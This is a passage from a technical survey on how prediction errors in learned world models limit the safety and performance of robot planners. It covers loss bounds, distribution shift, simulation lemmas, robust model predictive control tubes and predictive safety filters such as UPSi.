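The planner brakes late and stops 60 centimetres from the target when it could have stopped 20 centimetres away, so its loss is 40. The largest error, $g$, is 30, so the theorem's bound on the loss is $2g = 60$. No smaller multiple of $g$ is a valid bound in general. If two plans have true costs of 0 and 60 and the model predicts 30 for both, a planner that chooses the worse plan loses 60.

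The theorem assumes that the search finds the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. If the search stops at a plan whose predicted cost is $\eta$ higher, the same argument bounds the loss by $2g + \eta$. The loss is measured only against the best candidate in $\mathcal U$, so the planner can have a loss of zero and still crash if all 300 plans in a batch end in the wall.

In the example, the model's two kinds of error have different effects. You and colleagues show that

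$$D(\hat u) - D(u^\star) \;\le\; \big[\hat D(u^\star) - D(u^\star)\big] + \big[D(\hat u) - \hat D(\hat u)\big] .$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the model overestimates the cost of the best plan, here 20. The second is the amount by which it underestimates the cost of the chosen plan, here 30. Overestimating the cost of the best plan can make the planner choose a worse one. But if the model never underestimates a cost, the executed plan is at least as good as predicted. With an underestimate, the robot can hit a wall when the model predicted that it would stop in time.

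For safety, only underestimates of cost matter. You et al. make the same claim about the loss, which is too strong because their own inequality also contains a term for overestimates. They suggest adding a penalty to the predicted cost that is at least as large as any underestimate, so that no bad plan can look better than the best plan really is. To choose the penalty, an engineer has to know how large the underestimates can be, which is again the error bound of premise 2.

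### Why a low average error gives no bound

Engineers usually measure a model's error as an average over held-out data. Write $\mu$ for the distribution of the recorded states and actions, $\nu$ for the distribution of those that the planner queries, and $\delta_\mu^2$ and $\delta_\nu^2$ for the mean squared prediction error under each. If the planner stays within the region that the data cover, and no case is more than $W$ times as likely under $\nu$ as under $\mu$, then

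$$\delta_\nu^2 \le W\, \delta_\mu^2 .$$

A planner that tries some motion 1,000 times as often as it occurs in the data may therefore have 1,000 times the validation error. If the planner leaves the covered region with any positive probability, no finite $W$ exists. You et al. prove that $\delta_\mu$ then gives no upper bound on $\delta_\nu$. The proof uses a model with zero error wherever there are data and an arbitrary error everywhere else. Its validation error is zero, but its error on the planner's queries has no upper limit.

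If the robot's records contain only slow braking, validating on more data of the same kind cannot distinguish two models that disagree only about fast braking. The planner itself causes the distribution shift away from these records, because it chooses which actions to try.

The lemma proves that such a model exists, but not that training produces one. You et al. also conclude that the correlation between validation error and success must tend to zero. This does not follow, because errors inside and outside the data might rise and fall together in practice, even though no theorem guarantees it.

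Their experiment suggests that the link between validation loss and planning success can be weak. Three copies of a latent world model, trained on PushT with different random seeds but otherwise identical, had validation losses of 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, while their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all the runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024. A score that compared predicted with actual trajectories on states the planner reached had a correlation of 0.62 with success. Within a single run, the version with the lowest validation loss solved 90% of the problems, and one saved an epoch earlier solved 98%.

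Three seeds are very few, and You and colleagues ask for a replication with five. The losses were also so close together that they could hardly have ranked the models. The result is good evidence that a small difference in validation loss means little, but a large one may still matter. Computing the better score requires executing plans, and selecting models by it did not beat selecting them by their success rate.

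Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-JEPA*, prove a limited positive result by making the planner's first candidates resemble the training data. They train a network that encodes short action sequences as numerical codes, which they call skills, and push the distribution of these codes towards the Gaussian from which the planner starts its search. If $q$ is the distribution of skills in the training data at the current state and $\pi_0$ the planner's starting distribution, then

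$$\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e] \;\le\; \mathbb E_{q}[e] + B \sqrt{\tfrac12\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0)} ,$$

where $e$ is the prediction error and $B$ the largest error possible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero when they coincide. At a divergence of 0.02 the penalty is a tenth of $B$. At 2 it equals $B$, and the inequality no longer excludes anything.

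Across three world models and four tasks, average success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%, and the gains vanished when Couso Coddou and colleagues removed the training term that reduces the mismatch. The inequality covers one prediction step and only the first batch of candidates, so it no longer applies directly once CEM refits its distribution. It also bounds an average, whereas the planner picks a single candidate. With 300 candidates, the average error can be 0.01 even if one candidate has an error of 3.

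### Models that rank policies in opposite orders

For a planner, ranking options correctly matters more than estimating their costs accurately. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases a definition of model exploitation on this idea. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which a system moves between finitely many states and earns a reward at each step. A policy $\pi$ chooses actions, possibly at random. Its value $J_T(\pi)$ is its expected total reward if the transition model $T$ is correct, with a reward $t$ steps ahead weighted by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma < 1$.

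Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi) .$$

If $T$ is the true model and $T'$ the learned one, an optimiser that moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the result predicted by $T'$ but worsens the true result.

A model is trivial if it assigns every policy the same value, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. By the main theorem, every pair of non-trivial models that are not equivalent is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy and all policies close enough to it.

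The proof compares the gradients of the policy's value under the two models. With finitely many states and actions, the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so it changes smoothly. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small change of policy can raise the value under one model and lower it under the other, which gives the reversed pair. If the gradients point in the same direction throughout the open subset, they do so for all policies, because a ratio of polynomials is determined everywhere by its values on an open set. The two models would then be equivalent, which contradicts the theorem's assumption.

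The conclusion is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. Two rankings that differ must either reverse the order of some pair of policies or differ only in ties, where two policies are equal under one model but not the other. The theorem rules out the second case when the set of policies is rich. The result still holds for sets restricted to policies within some margin of the best, or to almost deterministic policies, so a designer can't avoid the problem by discarding poor or very random policies.

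Such a reversal need not be dangerous. The two policies may differ in value by only a millionth, or the planner may never choose either of them. Value measures reward rather than safety, and a reversal between two safe policies can't cause a crash. A planner that chooses from a short list may avoid reversals altogether, because the theorem doesn't cover finite sets of policies. The paper gives an example with three policies that every transition model ranks in the same order. It is an open question which finite sets allow models to differ without reversing any pair.

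### The safe horizon

To separate harmless reversals from serious ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies and each sees a difference of more than $\varepsilon$ in favour of its own preference. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action, that is, the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. Then no $\varepsilon$-exploitation is possible as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

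$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the most a policy can earn in one step, an error of $\delta = 0.01$ gives a horizon of $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps. An error of 0.0001 gives $(2 + \sqrt{40{,}000})/2 = 101$ steps. A model a hundred times more accurate therefore allows a horizon only about nine times as long. At 40 decisions per second, 11 steps last 0.28 seconds and 101 steps last 2.5 seconds.

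The formula comes from the simulation lemma, a result that Kearns and Singh published in 2002. It limits how much the value of one policy can differ between two models. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found its sharpest possible form. Their proof tracks how much the two models' predictions overlap. At each step the models share at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of their probability, so after $t$ steps they still share at least $(1-\delta)^t$. In the worst case, the rest earns the full reward in one model and nothing in the other. Summing over all steps, with the same rewards in both models and $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, gives

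$$|J_T(\pi) - J_{T'}(\pi)| \;\le\; h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta} .$$

For $h = 11$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is $11 - 11/1.1 = 1$. If no policy's value differs by more than 1 between the models, the same bound holds for each policy in a pair, and $h = 11$ is exactly the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$.

The original lemma added a new error at every step, so the total mispredicted probability could exceed 100%. For $h = 100$ and $\delta = 0.02$, its bound on the difference is 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr's version gives 66. They also show, using the same argument as for the three braking plans, that the best policy according to the model loses at most twice the bound when it runs in the true system.

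Even this sharp bound is nearly useless for most learned models of robots, because they are deterministic and predict a single next state. If the true system is also deterministic and its next state differs from the prediction by a micrometre, the two distributions put all their probability on different states. The total variation distance is then 1, the same as for an error of ten metres. The safe horizon shrinks to $1 + \varepsilon$, which is two steps for $\varepsilon = 1$.

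Randomness in the true system helps a little. Suppose the robot's next position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the model gets only the mean wrong. A total variation distance of 0.01 then corresponds to an error of a quarter of a millimetre in the mean. An engineer would have to guarantee that accuracy for every state and action to get a horizon of 11 steps. The exploitability paper leaves continuous states, such as positions and speeds, to future work.

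### Measuring the error as a distance

A bound that treats a small miss as a small error has to use a distance between states. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a simulation lemma of this kind for deterministic systems. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ be the largest distance between the predicted and the true next state over all states and actions. If the reward function is known exactly, then

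$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma L_r (1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1 - \gamma L_f (1+L_\pi)\big)} \; \varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} .$$

The numbers $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a difference between two inputs. The lemma requires $\gamma L_f (1+L_\pi) < 1$.

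A fixed sequence of actions does not react to the state, so $L_\pi = 0$. With $L_f = L_r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is 90, and a prediction error of 1 millimetre changes the value by at most 0.09. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 9,900 and the bound is 9.9. A tenfold increase in the effective horizon therefore raises the bound about a hundredfold. This growth is quadratic because the error in the state can increase at every step, and the error in the total reward sums these errors. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for another class of models.

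The condition on the Lipschitz constants is hard to meet once the robot reacts to what it observes. With $L_f = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy may change its action by only about 0.01 units per unit change in the state. A robot that replans can violate any such limit. If it passes an obstacle on the left from one position and on the right from a position a millimetre away, its action jumps and $L_\pi$ is infinite. Timor and colleagues leave open the case where the condition fails.

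They also tested the bound, which held in all 525 configurations but was typically loose. At the median, it was 29 times the actual difference on linear systems with quadratic rewards and 286 times on a set of synthetic problems. In the least favourable configurations, the actual difference came within about 0.1% of the bound, so a better proof could not remove the looseness in general.

Some versions replace the worst-case error with an average over the states that a policy visits. *SPiDR* (2025) does this for safety costs, which count undesirable events. The expected safety cost in a simulator differs from that in the true system by at most $\gamma L_C/(1-\gamma)$ times the simulator's average error, where $L_C$ is the Lipschitz constant that the proof assumes for the safety cost. The error is the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's and the true system's next-state distributions,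 which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. If both systems are deterministic, it is the distance between the two next states, which avoids the problem with total variation.

The average is taken over the states that the policy visits in the simulator, so an engineer can generate as many of them as necessary. Measuring the error in those states still requires knowing what the true system would do there. The average also depends on the policy, so a planner that searches for better plans changes which states are included. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a similar bound for all policies in a set at once, but has to assume that one Lipschitz constant holds for every policy's value.

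Lipschitz assumptions are poorly suited to collisions. A cost function that assigns 1 to a crash and 0 to a near miss has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the cost jumps when the stopping point moves past the wall by any amount. A cost that rises gradually as the robot approaches the wall avoids the jump, but the theorem then bounds that cost rather than the probability of a crash.

### Bounds from finite data

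All these results start from a model error that someone already knows. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, try to derive the limit on a planner's loss from the amount of training data. JEPAs, or joint-embedding predictive architectures, are a family of latent world models that includes LeWorldModel. The loss in this theory is the probability of reaching the goal with the best plan minus the probability with the chosen plan. For a plan of $T$ steps, it is at most

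$$2\,T\,c_3 \sqrt{\max_a R(a)} ,$$

where $R(a)$ is the model's average training error for action $a$ on unlimited data. The factor $c_3$ depends on how much more common goal states are than starting states, and it becomes very large if some starting states are rare.

Cui and colleagues then bound $R(a)$ by two parts. One is the information that a latent state with $k$ numbers can't represent, which shrinks as $k$ grows. The other is the error from having only $n$ samples, which grows with $k$. It includes the term

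$$\big(8k\kappa^2 + 2k^2\kappa^4\big)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{n}} + p\right) ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest value that any of the $k$ numbers can take and $p$ is the probability that the bound fails.

With $k = 100$ and $\kappa = 1$, the first factor is 20,800. A loss in probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. Bringing it below 1 for a single step would take more than 100 billion samples, even if $c_3$ were 1 and every other error term were zero. This number depends heavily on $\kappa$. The theory gives the latent state a length of 1, so $\kappa$ could be as small as 0.1 if all 100 numbers in the state always had the same magnitude. The first factor would then be 10, and about 13,000 samples would be enough. But such an encoder could vary only the signs of its numbers, and the calculation still leaves out the term for the flexibility of the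 neural networks.

The theorem also requires low error for every action, including actions that are rare in the data, and its multi-step version assumes deterministic transitions. The accompanying experiments are consistent with the trend it predicts. In one, the success rate on PushT fell from 64.0% to 6.7% as the planning horizon grew from 25 to 75. The experiments don't compare the value of the bound with an actual loss.

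A model that has learned to predict one step perfectly may still not be good enough for planning. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) proves that, for linear dynamics and a linear encoder, an optimally trained model predicts the average latent state correctly over any fixed number of steps. This can fail with nonlinear models because the second prediction starts from the average of the states that could follow the first action, and the outcome from that average state generally differs from the average outcome across the possible states.

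You et al. derive a numerical bound differently, by assuming that the prediction error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the training data, with a known constant. On synthetic systems where they could compute that constant, the bound always held, but it was 20.5 for an average loss of 0.61 and 564 for a loss of 11.9. For a physical robot, the data alone can't determine the constant, because it describes a region without data.

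The bounds can give usable numbers when more is known about the robot. Suppose the model's error in the robot's acceleration never exceeds 0.2 metres per second squared, whatever the speed and the command. Over a plan of one second, the predicted position is then off by at most $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 1^2 = 0.1$ metres. If the cost is the distance to a target position at the end of that second, the gap $g$ is at most 10 centimetres, and the planner ends at most 20 centimetres further from the target than the best candidate would. A margin of 10 centimetres is enough to keep the robot off the wall at that moment, because safety depends only on the prediction error for the chosen plan. The calculation works because the error bound covers every plan, the horizon is short and the cost is in metres. The theorems do not supply the limit of 0.2, which has to come from physics or from measurements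 on the robot.

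## Safety proofs that assume a bound on model error

When the model's error has a known limit, such as 0.2 metres per second squared, a controller can use that limit to keep a robot safe during one short plan. Robust model predictive control (MPC), which allows for every error within a stated limit, extends this protection to all later steps.

### Planning inside a tube

Consider a robot that drives down a corridor and must stay within 0.5 metres of the centre line. Let $x_k$ be its sideways offset in metres at step $k$ and $u_k$ its steering correction, and suppose that

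$$x_{k+1} = 1.1\,x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.01 .$$

Without steering, an offset grows by 10% per step. The planner predicts as if the disturbance $w_k$, which includes the model's error, were zero. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, give a construction for linear models with any number of state variables. For this robot it has four steps:

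1. Bound the error of a single step, here by 0.01.
2. Grow a tube around the plan. If $r_i$ is the largest possible distance between the planned and the true offset after $i$ steps, then $r_0 = 0$ and $r_{i+1} = 1.1\,r_i + 0.01$.
3. Tighten the constraints. The planned offset at step $i$ must stay within $0.5 - r_i$, so that the true offset stays within 0.5.
4. Require the last part of the tube to lie in a terminal set, as under premise 4.

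After 20 steps the tube has a half-width of 0.57 metres, which is wider than the corridor allows, so no plan of 20 steps passes the check. The usual remedy is feedback, where at each step the robot also steers against its current deviation from the plan by 0.3 times that deviation. Each step then multiplies the existing deviation by 0.8 instead of 1.1, and the half-width stays below $0.01/(1-0.8) = 0.05$ metres. The planner can now use offsets of up to 0.45 metres, but it has to leave up to $0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.015$ units of steering free for the feedback.

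Suppose the steering can't exceed 0.06. The backup controller $u = -0.3x$ respects this limit as long as the offset is at most 0.2. The next offset is then at most $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.17$, so the robot never leaves the set of offsets up to 0.2, which can serve as the terminal set. If a plan ends within 0.15 of the centre line, the robot is certain to end in this set, because the tube adds less than 0.05.

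### Why one safe plan implies the next

With feedback, the margins for the first three steps of a plan are 0.01, 0.018 and 0.0244. Suppose the robot has a valid plan, executes the first action and ends up 0.01 away from where the model predicted. Two steps later, feedback has reduced the effect of this error to $0.8^2 \times 0.01 = 0.0064$. That later moment was three steps away when the plan was made, so its margin was 0.0244. After the first action it is only two steps away, so the required margin drops to 0.018, and the difference is exactly 0.0064. The same calculation works for every other step, so the rest of the old plan still satisfies the tightened constraints.

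The old plan is now one step too short. As under premise 4, one step of the backup controller extends it to full length, and the plan still ends in the terminal set with the required margin. If the robot has a valid plan at the start and the error bound holds, it has a valid plan at every later step. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

This satisfies much of premise 3, because the optimiser has to succeed only once, and after that the old plan serves as the fallback. The proof also doesn't depend on the cost function, which lets Aswani and colleagues use two models side by side. They use a learned model to predict the cost and a simple linear model with a known error bound to check the constraints. If the learned model is wrong, the robot may perform poorly, but it still satisfies the constraints.

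These controllers do not use the learned model to check the constraints, even though it may be more accurate than the linear model. Unless the learned model's accuracy is proved separately, the worst case has to include both the linear model's error and any correction the learned part might add. A correction that improves the average prediction can therefore make the provable bound worse.

The same argument can protect a robot from any planner, including one that searches a latent world model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, describe a filter that takes the command $u_{\text{des}}$ from a learned controller and solves

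$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2$$

subject to the tightened constraints and the terminal set. If some safe plan begins with the proposed command, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest command that does begin a safe plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, extend the idea to nonlinear systems with a model learned from data. Such a predictive safety filter needs only a small terminal set, because planning enlarges the region in which the robot can operate. A common alternative computes the whole safe set in advance on a grid of states, and Schoellig and colleagues note that its cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

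### Where the error bound comes from

Aswani and colleagues assume that the linear model's error lies in a known bounded set for all permitted states and actions. They call the assumption unrestrictive, because a continuous error on a bounded region is always bounded. Continuity guarantees that a bound exists but doesn't give its size. They suggest finding the size from the residuals, the errors that remain on the recorded data after fitting.

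Residuals, like validation error, do not bound the model's error at points that nobody has measured. For example, a patch of oil five centimetres wide might lie between two places where the robot has tested its brakes. Collecting more data narrows the gaps between measurements but does not eliminate them.

A smoothness assumption bounds the error between measured points. Suppose the error at a measured point is 0.002 and changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. At a point 0.05 units away, the error is then at most $0.002 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.007$. But the limit of 0.1 is an assumption about places where nobody has measured the error. It fails for the patch of oil, and for a gripper that touches an object, because the forces on the gripper change abruptly at contact. Conformal prediction, which calibrates a bound on held-out data, doesn't need smoothness but gives a different kind of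 guarantee.

### Gaussian processes

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* that reliable error estimates are impossible for arbitrary functions. They split the true dynamics into a known model and an unknown error $g$, and learn $g$ with a Gaussian process. This statistical model gives a prediction $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ for every state-action pair $z$, and $\sigma(z)$ grows with distance from the data. The engineer must choose a kernel, a function that specifies how closely the values of $g$ at two points are related. The kernel also defines a norm $\lVert g \rVert_k$, which is large for functions that vary quickly.

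If $\lVert g \rVert_k \le B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|\mu(z) - g(z)| \le \beta\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for all } z, \qquad \beta = B + 4s\sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)} ,$$

where $s$ measures the noise in the data and $\gamma$ is the most information that the given number of measurements could provide about $g$. The bound holds at all points at once, so it also covers whatever the planner chooses to query, as premise 2 requires.

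The weak point is $B$, because the data can't show which value is right. With $s = 0.01$, $\gamma = 50$ and $\delta = 0.01$, assuming $B = 1$ gives $\beta \approx 1.3$, while $B = 10$ gives $\beta \approx 10.3$, so the same data can yield error bounds that differ by a factor of about eight. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate the danger with a car on hilly ground and a gap in the measurements. With badly chosen kernel settings, the Gaussian process makes wrong predictions in the gap and understates its uncertainty.

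Koller and colleagues use the error bound to build a tube of ellipsoids around the robot's predicted states. At each step, they pass the current ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the dynamics and enlarge it to cover both the model error and the approximation error. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot respects all its limits throughout its operation. This guarantee is much stronger than one that covers each decision separately, but it requires a safe terminal set and a backup controller from the start, which they admit are difficult to find for general systems. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum.

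The computing time needed to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of data points. For large data sets, engineers therefore prefer neural networks, which come with no such confidence bound.

### Estimating how fast the error can change

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, obtain a bound for neural networks by estimating the smoothness from data. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the model's error. If every point in a region is within distance $b$ of a training point, and the error at the training points is at most $e$, then the error anywhere in the region is at most

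$$\varepsilon = L\,b + e .$$

To estimate $L$, Knuth and colleagues draw many batches of point pairs, compute how fast the error changes between the two points of each pair, and record the largest value in each batch. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives the types of distribution that these maxima can follow when the batches are very large. One type, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end, which equals $L$. Knuth and colleagues fit this distribution, test the fit, and add a margin so that the estimate is at least $L$ with probability $\rho$.

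The planner keeps to a trusted domain around the training data, where the bound applies. It also accepts a step only if the robot can steer back to the plan within one further step, so errors don't accumulate. To check this, Knuth and colleagues also need the Lipschitz constants of two parts of the network. With three independent estimates, the guarantee holds over the whole run with probability $\rho^3$, or about 92.7% for their $\rho = 0.975$.

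That figure is less certain than it looks, because the theory holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches, and one experiment with a robot arm had just 275 extra samples for estimating $L$. Passing the test of fit shows only that the data are consistent with the distribution. If all the samples miss a narrow patch where the error changes quickly, the estimate won't account for it. The method therefore replaces an assumption about smoothness with one about how the largest slopes are distributed.

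The guarantee held in simulation for a quadrotor with six state variables. Knuth and colleagues used nine million training points and another million to estimate $L$, and got $\varepsilon = 0.134$. The quadrotor never collided across 500 plans around obstacles. With a planner that used the same kind of model but ignored the trusted domain, the quadrotor completely failed to follow its plans. Its largest deviation averaged about 10, compared with 0.003 when the planner respected the domain.

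The method assumes that the true system has no randomness and that the robot has at least as many controls as state variables. An arm that accepts a velocity command for each joint meets the second condition. The robot in front of the wall doesn't, because it has two state variables, distance and speed, but only one control, which makes it brake or accelerate.

### Contraction metrics

Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, remove the requirement on the number of controls. They train a tracking controller together with a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance under which the controlled robot approaches its planned trajectory at some rate $\lambda$. Model error pushes the robot away again. With their controller for the car and the quadrotor, the net rate of approach is

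$$\lambda - L\sqrt{\overline m / \underline m}\,(1+\delta_u) ,$$

where $\overline m$ and $\underline m$ are the largest and smallest factors by which the metric stretches squared distances, and $\delta_u$ limits how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation.

Chou and colleagues report constants that give a net rate of about 0.03 for the simulated car, so its tube stops growing at some width. For the quadrotor the rate is about −0.06, and the tube keeps growing throughout the plan. They acknowledge that a negative rate restricts the planner to short horizons. The rates differ mainly because of the metric and the controller, since $L$ was nearly the same for both systems (0.006 and 0.007).

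Chou and colleagues use an error bound that depends on where the robot is. The bound is small near training points where the model is accurate and rises with distance from them, so the planner tends to stay near those points. In simulation, the robot stayed inside the tube around its planned path in all 50 trials with a car, all 65 with a quadrotor, and all 10 with a rope that had 22 state variables and only two controls. Finding a plan took between one and nine minutes on average. The guarantee depends on about five constants, which are estimated by extreme value statistics. If each estimate holds with a probability of 97.5%, the guarantee holds with a probability of only 88%.

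### UPSi, a safety filter for neural network ensembles

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes UPSi, the most direct attempt to build a predictive safety filter on ordinary neural networks. UPSi uses an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts the average next state and the size of the random noise around it. The networks tend to agree where training data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce.

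UPSi compares this disagreement with the noise. For a single state variable, let $\bar\sigma^2$ be the noise variance that the ensemble predicts and $\hat\sigma^2$ the variance of the five average predictions. The filter trusts the model at a state-action pair if

$$\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \hat\sigma^2} \ge \xi .$$

The pairs that pass form the certain set. With $\xi = 0.9$, the variance from disagreement can be at most a ninth of the noise variance. UPSi requires the whole tube to stay within this set, which keeps the filter from choosing plans that rely on predictions the networks disagree about.

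The tube consists of ellipsoids. With one state variable, the update for its half-width simplifies to

$$r_{i+1} = |F_i|\, r_i + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\bar\sigma_i + e_i .$$

This is the corridor robot's tube, except that the numbers change from step to step. $F_i$ is the factor by which the dynamics and the feedback together change a small deviation. The second term is the largest noise that the filter allows for, and $e_i$ covers the error from treating nonlinear dynamics as linear. To calculate $e_i$, an engineer must know how quickly the slope of the true dynamics and the size of the noise can change.

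The formula has no term for an error in the networks' average prediction. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead assume that this prediction is correct inside the certain set (Assumption 3). They also assume that the networks never underestimate the noise there (Assumption 2). Their theorem that the tube contains every state the robot could reach depends on both assumptions.

They argue that a suitable starting value for the predicted variance can enforce Assumption 2, and that Assumption 3 typically holds if the networks are large enough. But networks trained on the same faulty data can all learn the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. For example, five networks trained on Tian and colleagues' Wall data, which has wrong position labels, might well agree on a movement half the true size. Assumption 3 is therefore a strong form of premise 2, requiring the systematic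 error to be zero within the certain set.

Recursive feasibility requires further assumptions. In the corridor example, arithmetic showed that the new tube fits inside the old one. For UPSi, Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the new tube is never wider than the old one at any given moment, and conclude that it lies inside. This doesn't follow if the tubes have different centres. For example, a tube with a half-width of 0.018 extends outside one with a half-width of 0.024 if their centres are 0.02 apart. The proof also needs a condition on how far the centre can move.

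### What the benchmark version of UPSi achieved

In one test, Frauenknecht and colleagues computed the full tube for Cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. They knew all the required constants because they had written the simulator. All 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the tube. The test covered one starting state and one sequence of planned actions.

The benchmarks use a simpler filter, and the paper states that the simplifications "break the formal guarantees". The tube leaves out the term $e_i$ and the feedback, and only its centre has to stay in the certain set. The filter may violate constraints at a high penalty, and it estimates the terminal set from earlier solutions. If the last valid plan runs out before the filter finds a new one, the filter passes the learned controller's action through unchecked.

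The tasks were to swing up a pendulum while avoiding a range of angles, to move a cart without dropping its pole, and to raise a drone by half a metre without tilting it more than 10 degrees. The baseline was XMPSC, an earlier filter based on network ensembles.

| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Share of the predicted distribution inside the tube | 70% | 95% | 40% |
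| Steps without a solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a solution, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions that UPSi changed after training | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Time to solve, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi led to fewer constraint violations than XMPSC during training, especially on Cartpole and Drone, and the controllers performed about as well as those trained without a filter. This is good evidence that checking for disagreement helps, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the program that ran was not the one the theorem describes. On Drone, the tube would miss the true state 60% of the time even if the networks predicted the distribution perfectly. No proof covers states outside the tube, though they don't necessarily violate a constraint.

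There were no experiments on hardware. They would hardly have been possible for the drone, because it can't wait 10 seconds for its next command. A network trained to imitate the filter might be fast enough, but a proof would then also have to cover the imitation errors. Frauenknecht and colleagues say faster solving should make tests on physical robots possible.

### Conservatism against rigour

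Researchers make these simplifications because a bound large enough to be valid can leave the robot no room to move. Chou and colleagues tested the effect of replacing their error bound with cruder ones. When they used the average training error, the quadrotor left its tube in 14 of 65 trials. When they used the largest training error, the tubes became so wide that the planner found no plan in any of the 65 trials. Yet for the rope, even the largest training error was too small, and the robot left its tube in 6 of 10 trials.

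An engineer also cannot safely shrink a bound just because it looks too large. In the quadrotor experiments of Knuth and colleagues, the largest deviation was about 0.01, less than a tenth of the guaranteed 0.134, so half that bound would still have held. In their obstacle test with a robot arm, the largest deviation was 0.107, just below the guaranteed 0.111, so halving the bound would have made it wrong.

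Better data and more feedback are safer ways to give the controller more room to operate. Schoellig and colleagues tested the effect of data by simulating their car on hilly ground with a speed limit. Without a margin for model error, the car exceeded the limit. A margin of two predicted standard deviations prevented the violations but made the drive less efficient. After they added measurements where data had been missing, the car recovered some of the lost efficiency and still kept to the limit.

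Some designers plan for the case where the bound is wrong. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can leave a predictive safety filter unable to find a valid plan. They add a second optimisation problem that penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. Its solutions lead the system back towards states where the original filter works. This suits limits that a robot can briefly exceed without harm, such as a recommended speed, but if the limit is a wall, the robot may crash before it recovers.

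## When safety is checked in a compressed representation of camera images

A tube or a barrier function needs a safety limit that an engineer can write as a formula, such as half a metre from the centre line. Nobody has a usable formula for sweets spilling out of an open bag, although anyone can recognise a spill in a camera image. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced latent safety filters for such cases. These filters learn from labelled images what counts as a failure and use a latent world model to predict whether an action will lead to one.

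### A safety value for latent states

People first label the recorded images as safe or failed. A classifier $\ell$ then learns to give a latent state $z$ a positive number if it is safe and a negative one if it is a failure. Since a failure can be unavoidable long before it is visible, the filter also needs a value $V(z)$ that takes the future into account. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, defines this value by a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

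$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\} .$$

$V(z)$ is the lowest margin that the robot will have from now on if it always acts as safely as possible. If $V(z)$ is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent failure.

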